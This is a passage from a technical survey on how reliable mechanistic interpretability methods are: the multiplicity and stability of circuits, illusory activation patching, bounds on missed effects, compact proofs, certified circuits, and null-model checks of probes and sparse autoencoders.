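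Their list of interpretations for another XOR network shows how this happens. One neuron has its lowest value when both inputs are 1, a higher value when both are 0, and its highest value when they differ. If the cut-off for counting the neuron as "on" falls between the first two values, the neuron computes "not both", and if it falls between the last two, the neuron computes XOR. The choice of cut-off therefore changes where the network is said to finish the calculation.

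Other differences are less important. At the lower cut-off, the same neuron could be an OR gate or a copy of one of its inputs, because the two differ only for a combination of values that never occurs. Adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit can also produce another perfect circuit. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. (These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation.) Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the decrease stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

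Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They could enumerate circuits only in its last part, which had three layers of three neurons and one output, and found 3,209 that worked on the training data. Each of these can be combined with any working circuit in the first part, or with the whole first part, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits. But this network is unusual in passing all its information through three neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how the number would grow in a language model.

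### Different circuits that do the same job

Checking every circuit in a language model is impossible. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components in one common description, so there are 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets to check. Researchers instead search with activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. A search method called ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those where replacing what they carry changes the output little. Each search returns one circuit, so a researcher has to search more than once to see alternatives.

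Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC 75 times on a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and the model must predict D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, with three independent samples for each.

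Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet circuits had almost the same accuracy on another sample from their band as on their own sample, with ratios from 0.99 to 1.02 across the five models.

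The circuits also worked across bands. Connections that appeared for only one type of prompt improved accuracy on the other types 81–97% as much as on that type. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by circuits for at least three of the five types recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference.

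To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

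This control makes the transfer results more convincing. The researchers also report an IIA of at least 0.94 for swaps between frequency bands in all but the smallest model, but this is weaker evidence because they swapped activations at the position where the model predicts the next word, and the best layer was usually at or near the end of the network. By then, the activation may already contain the finished answer, so a successful swap doesn't show that the model computed both answers in the same way.

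Their results also show that circuit error depends on what counts as the circuit. A strict test keeps only the chosen connections. A looser test, which is more common, keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one chosen connection. For the core shared by all five prompt types, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A low error under this test can therefore depend on connections that the search rejected.

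### From circuits to a regulatory filing

*Explanation Multiplicity* varies the analysis more widely, on one model and one task. The model is GPT-2 small, and the task is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to", the model should answer "Anna". The study crosses seven choices, each with options from published software:

- the objective used to find the circuit;
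- the way to remove a component's contribution;
- the kind of corrupted prompt;
- the metric used to evaluate the circuit;
- the threshold that determines its size;
- the wording of the prompt;
- the random seed that selects the examples.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

The study then turns each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A fixed program reports which layers contribute most and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, described a distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a sparse circuit mainly in late layers. Under the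 paper's proposed rule, a statement is suitable for filing only if at least 80% of defensible analyses produce it. Stricter versions of the rule require a higher percentage.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. Nearly 2,700 circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and all of them produced the most common statement. When the study compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the share of differing pairs fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but two competent analysts could still disagree about where in the model it is.

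Among the seven choices, the evaluation metric mattered most, but fixing it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference, so an analyst who changes only the seed could miss most of the instability.

The combinations that produced circuits were also spread unevenly across the four metrics. One metric accounted for 52% of them, instead of the planned 25%, because the size rule rejected many circuits under the other three. The 73.2% figure therefore depends partly on which options the software supports and which analyses were kept. A repeat on Pythia-160m is planned.

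### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* checks whether two circuits get the same prompts right, and concludes that its circuits are not functionally interchangeable. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.015.

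| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Overlap | Averages of 0.37 to 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other prompts | Agreement on individual prompts |
| Result | Mostly similar accuracy | Agreement close to chance |

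These findings can both be true. Suppose two circuits each answer 90 of 100 prompts correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are equally accurate and would agree on about 82 prompts, which is the number expected by chance, so kappa would be close to zero.

The Pythia results may follow this pattern. In the four larger models, circuits had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96. Two circuits with the same accuracy in this range would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts if their mistakes were unrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues observed agreement of 78% to 93%, so kappa, which they did not report, could also be low.

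A low kappa alone doesn't show that circuits use different mechanisms. Two incomplete versions of one mechanism could fail on different prompts because each lacks a different part. This is a particular concern in the GPT-2 study, where about a third of the circuits had only ten connections and accuracy at the low end was close to 50%. But kappa was also below 0.05 at every larger circuit size, so weak circuits can't be the whole explanation.

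The studies therefore measure different things, and they also differ in design. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and used circuits that mostly performed well, while the GPT-2 study varied the method and kept many poor circuits. A more direct comparison would take only the accurate circuits from the GPT-2 study and test whether connections found with one method improve circuits found with another. Until then, the evidence supports treating circuits as interchangeable when the prompts change, but not when the whole analysis changes.

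### Measuring instability without counting circuits

Researchers can look for other circuits that fit the same behaviour by repeating a search under slightly different conditions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They examined GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and naming a later year than the one in the prompt.

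The instability begins with the importance of individual connections, which varies across inputs. In GPT-2, the exact effect of removing a connection often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based method, often had a standard deviation larger than the mean. Small changes in the data can therefore push a connection above or below the cut-off for inclusion.

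The researchers used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each one. They also tried this with new datasets of the same kind and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
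| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap probably looks worst partly because each dataset repeats some examples and so contains less information. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

Changing the method can matter more than changing the data. On the year task, seven versions of the search produced circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Some of this variation is due to size, since a circuit with 10 connections can have an overlap of at most 0.36 with one that has 28, even if the larger contains the smaller. The six errors are so similar that they give almost no reason to prefer one circuit over another.

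A practical check would include these steps:

1. Repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average overlap.
2. Change how the search removes a component's contribution, for example by using its average activation instead of its activation on a corrupted prompt.
3. Repeat the search with a different algorithm and compare circuits of similar size.
4. Test each circuit on the data used to find the others, keeping only the chosen connections.

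Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The first step can take a lot of compute. ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours to produce the 75 Pythia circuits, or roughly ten each, so 100 repeats for one circuit would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. With fewer repeats, a researcher can keep the connections that appear in most of them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

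The fourth step matters because low overlap has several possible causes. More data can reduce noise in the search, but it can't help when several different circuits fit the behaviour. Circuits that transfer well may be versions of one mechanism, as in the Pythia study, even though their overlap is far below 0.8.

Repeated searches can return highly overlapping circuits even when a different circuit would also fit the behaviour, because they reveal only the circuits that the method can find. Suppose a model has two complete routes to an answer, and one has a slightly larger effect. A search that always keeps the stronger route would return the same circuit every time, although the other would work too.

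### When a successful swap may mislead

IIA has a similar problem, because swapping the wrong activations can still produce the right output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third.

In normal use, only the third unit carries x to the output. Suppose the network receives 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction that mixes the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is normally zero, but patching them together creates a route that the network wasn't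 using.

These aren't the only two directions that work. For a direction v of length one, patching changes the output by

(new x − old x) × (a·v) × (b·v)

Here a = (1, 0, 1) holds the weights from the input and b = (0, 2, 1) holds the weights to the output. Infinitely many directions v satisfy (a·v)(b·v) = 1, and each gives a perfect result.

Makelov and colleagues propose a check for such cases. They use the network's weights to find and remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, then patch along the rest to see whether the output still changes. In the example, only the second unit remains. It is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect, which reveals the problem.

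They applied the check to GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They used optimisation to find one direction inside an MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They then patched in the opposite order of names and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

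| Direction | Fall in preference | Fall after removing the ineffective part | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| In the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared, and patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct preference. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and other experiments supported its role in the task. The size of the MLP direction's initial effect also depended on the metric. It changed few answers on its own, but several components with similar effects could together change an answer.

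Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The small network supports part of their objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the normal route and divides the rest into an ineffective unit and an inactive one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so there is more reason to treat the MLP direction as artificial. The dispute is partly about whether an explanation has to describe the normal route or only let researchers predict and control the output.

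### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Searches for an algorithm often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that each intermediate variable has its own coordinates. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a network can have perfect IIA with any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

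- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations at each layer;
- every possible output can arise from some activation at each layer;
- the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The result holds because an unrestricted map can act like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can encode what the algorithm would do and return an activation that produces the algorithm's output. The network itself doesn't need to use the algorithm's variables. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs.

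In experiments, training often found such a map. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks to map between Pythia models and an algorithm for indirect object identification. With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out examples was nearly perfect even for models with random weights, which could not perform the task. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model. Flexible maps did not always succeed. On a different task in a small network, one algorithm's IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network.

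A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how flexible the map was. Reporting scores for several levels of map complexity would show how much the result depends on the map, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose the right level. Requiring a linear map excludes the lookup-table solutions but misses variables that the network stores nonlinearly. This requirement doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since all the successful directions in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network are linear.

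## Methods that bound what they have missed

Repeating a circuit search shows how much the results vary, but not how much a component that every search missed could matter. Some methods report a bound on this, such as "no omitted component changes the output by more than 0.1" or "the network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly". When such a method fails, its bound is too loose to exclude anything, and researchers call it vacuous.

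### Why fast estimates miss components

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. In Chinchilla, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, so testing them all is impractical. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient

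Researchers use activation patching to check the components with the largest estimates. This removes false positives but misses components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common causes of these false negatives.

Saturation is one way a gradient can miss a large effect. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in the input barely alters that attention, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. Suppose the attention weight is σ(s) and the corrupted prompt lowers s from 10 to 0. The weight falls from almost 1 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.0005.

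The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the negative effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly. It also repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through each layer in turn, which disrupts the cancellation. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, these changes reduced the number of false negatives but could not rule them out.

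In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that such fixes are incomplete because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. Their reliability score estimates this error and divides it by the size of the original estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In GPT-2, an attention head known to detect repeated names had the seventh-largest effect on indirect object identification, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, above the suggested cut-off of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this cut-off flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures some components exactly and uses their errors to correct the estimates for others.

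### A limit on the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues also devised a test for all the components that nobody has checked individually:

1. Rank the components with AtP* and set aside the top ones (1,024 in their examples).
2. Patch many random subsets of the remaining components.
3. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't.
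4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on each component's effect, and report the largest.

Suppose a researcher patches 2,000 subsets, and a certain component is in 200 of them. Patching those 200 changes the output by 0.54 on average, and patching the other 1,800 changes it by 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The estimated effect is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.3 × √(1/200 + 1/1,800) = 0.022. The 99% upper limit is therefore 0.04 + 2.34 × 0.022, or about 0.09. With four times as many subsets and the same averages, the limit would be about 0.07.

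If the largest limit for any remaining component is 0.11, the researcher can be 99% confident that none of them has a larger effect. In one of the paper's examples, the test found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling with more samples.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the expected estimate is

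true effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with the others)

where p is the chance that a subset includes any given component. With p = 0.1, a component with an effect of 0.3 and interactions adding up to −3 would have an expected estimate of zero, so the limit could be falsely reassuring. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets.

Even a correct limit covers only the effect of patching one component at a time. If two components can do the same job, patching either one alone may change nothing, even if patching both makes the answer wrong. The effects are also averages over the chosen prompts, so a component that matters only for prompts with one particular name may have a small average effect.

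### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a network into a proven lower bound on its accuracy. They used different random seeds to train 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

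The proposed explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A path from the last number to the output bypasses the head but has little effect.

A proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the values that would reduce accuracy the most, so a wrong explanation can make the bound loose but never false.

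The researchers wrote 102 versions of the proof and measured each one's length in arithmetic operations. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
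| Same, without allowing for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network, but it must check all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The second uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on every simplified sequence containing only the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it must be right on the original sequence too. The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. For example, they assume the worst case for numbers well below the largest, which loses little accuracy because the head hardly attends to them.

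The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the proofs combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their combined effect is always zero, but a proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10.

A vacuous bound doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong. The last two proofs in the table make the same approximation, but one guarantees 63.3% accuracy and the other almost nothing. Using one type of proof on many networks gives better evidence. Several proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of a number. The closer this was to being true of a network, the tighter the bound tended to be.

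### How small errors add up

Four matrices multiplied together determine how much attention each number gets. Approximating their product by its main direction leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

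The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit grows from layer to layer:

limit after a layer = K × limit before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper bound on the accumulated error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.40 after four and about 295 after ten. The actual error might remain tiny throughout.

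The paper aims in part to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network. It shows how the explanation could come from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to rebuild the activations at many layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. With a training penalty that reduced this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

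Proofs have been more successful for small networks that do mathematics. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to networks with MLPs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for such networks, but neither explanation led to a useful bound. A new explanation that unified them guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and verifying this was about three times faster than checking every input. The bound was weaker for the other 55%, which could reflect a flaw in the explanation or in the proof.

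### Circuits with guarantees

An ordinary circuit search checks that the circuit matches the network on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the two to agree, within a set tolerance, on every input in a region around each sampled input. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses verification software to prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ. The search removes a component only if the guarantee still holds without it.

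They compared this with an ordinary search on small image-recognition networks. The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, guaranteed | Time for guaranteed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
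| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the guaranteed circuits hold across the region because the search is designed to ensure it. The ordinary search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere close to the images used to find them. A few extra components were enough to prevent these failures.

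Hadad and colleagues can also set a lower limit on the size of a valid circuit. For example, if every valid circuit must contain component A and at least one of B and C, no valid circuit can have fewer than two components. If a search finds a valid circuit of that size, no smaller one exists.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee stability when the dataset changes. They run any circuit search on many random subsets of the examples. A component is in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, each decision stays the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

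r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance of leaving out each example. Setting both τ and p to 0.9 gives r = 4, and each run then uses about a tenth of the data. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only stability, so a search that made the same mistake on every subset would also pass.

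Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify what an attention head attends to when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify that one head kept its main target on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one. The largest changes they tested, 0.002, are about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change of wording.

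For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases. The heads may well be stable in many of the cases where the search found no counterexample but the method couldn't prove stability. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin.

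### What the guarantees cover

Reconstruction error and overlap between seeds are usually averages, which can hide rare failures. A bound applies to every case in a stated class, but the class differs between methods.

| Method | Cases covered | Largest model studied | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after AtP* | Every unchecked component, averaged over the prompts | 12 billion parameters | Statistical, if effects add up |
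| Compact proofs | Every input for the task | Useful bounds for whole networks only with one layer | Proof |
| Hadad and colleagues | Every input near the samples | Small image networks | Proof |
| Anani and colleagues | Every dataset within a few edits | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) among language models | Statistical |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every tiny change to the input's numbers | 355 million parameters | Proof in the first layer, partly sampled beyond it |

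The only method here that has been applied to models with billions of parameters gives a statistical bound for single components. The proofs for whole networks also need a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for "output the largest number" but not for "don't deceive the user". Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, which might work for larger models but would no longer give a proof.

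A tight bound also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound without explaining anything, so Gross and colleagues consider the proof's length as well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how two circuits can both have a perfect guarantee. A network of six components always outputs the second of its two binary inputs. One component copies the second input, so it works as a circuit by itself. Another copies the first input, and a third calculates the XOR of both inputs. Combining the outputs of those two with XOR also gives the second input. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and removing any part of either circuit breaks it. The first is smaller, but that doesn't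 make it a truer description of the network, which contains both.

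## Testing the diagnostics where there is nothing to find

Most diagnostics give only a score, which is harder to interpret than a proven bound. A score of 0.9 for an SAE feature's description is little evidence of a discovery if features from an untrained network also score 0.9. Researchers can check by running the same method on a null model, a case built to contain nothing of the kind they are looking for. Several common scores are nearly as high on null models as on real ones.

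### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situation. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 50,000 spots and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 will pass by chance.

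Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can produce plausible results even on untrained networks. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several principal components of the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

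Their proposal extends the treatment of circuits as statistical estimates to explanations of every kind. A researcher would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors, and would then test the result against a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is that the same method would do as well on a network with random weights. To test this, a researcher applies the method to B randomised networks and computes

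p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on 20 random networks. Sentiment probes on BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, BERT's probes did significantly better only at the middle layers. The test was strict, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that matches the real one raises it to 0.095. Correcting for tests on 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks. The sentiment probes' advantage also grew towards the later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference there.

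A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a review containing "awful" looks different from one containing "wonderful". The probe therefore correctly detected information about sentiment in the activations, and comparing the random network with the trained one tests only whether training put that information there. Méloux and colleagues call the test a very low bar, since an explanation that passes may still be one of many that fit.

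### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. The main score was fuzzing, in which a language model reads texts with some tokens highlighted and judges from the description whether the feature is active on those tokens.

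For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The smallest models showed a clearer gap between trained and random weights. In a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. The descriptions then scored close to chance, which shows that fuzzing responds to a complete lack of pattern.

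The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for a feature equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. A feature for a single word is easy to describe and so rightly scores high, but its score is not evidence of a learned computation. High entropy alone isn't evidence of one either, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average scores don't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

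### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of null model keeps the trained language model and limits what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns each feature's direction and activation threshold.
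- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows averages over three seeds for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Single-feature probing predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most relevant feature. Guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing tries to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

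| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

On a fourth metric, the accuracy of automatic feature descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs holds only if the best baseline is chosen separately for each metric. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but falls well short on editing. In 30 comparisons covering three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Because each SAE had only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained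 SAEs and baselines perform equally well.

The soft-frozen SAE is also a doubtful null model. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting direction. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31. Editing still scored 0.681 and probing 0.637 under the stricter limit, so most of the performance did not depend on large turns.

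Selection probably explains part of the probing result. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the test used whichever one best predicted the concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance.

They also tested reconstruction on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Reconstruction was also uninformative for the NLA started on false statements.

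### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers often compare SAE designs using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its evaluations and recommends abandoning two of them:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important to one concept's probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for related concepts.
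- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data where two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then removes the features for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin began the audit by measuring noise, running each test five times on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. The last column below shows the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level, about 3.9 standard deviations.

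| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, removing 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, removing 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

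If the noise is similar for other SAEs, the 0.029 gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen-decoder SAE on single-feature probing would be too small to distinguish them with one run of each.

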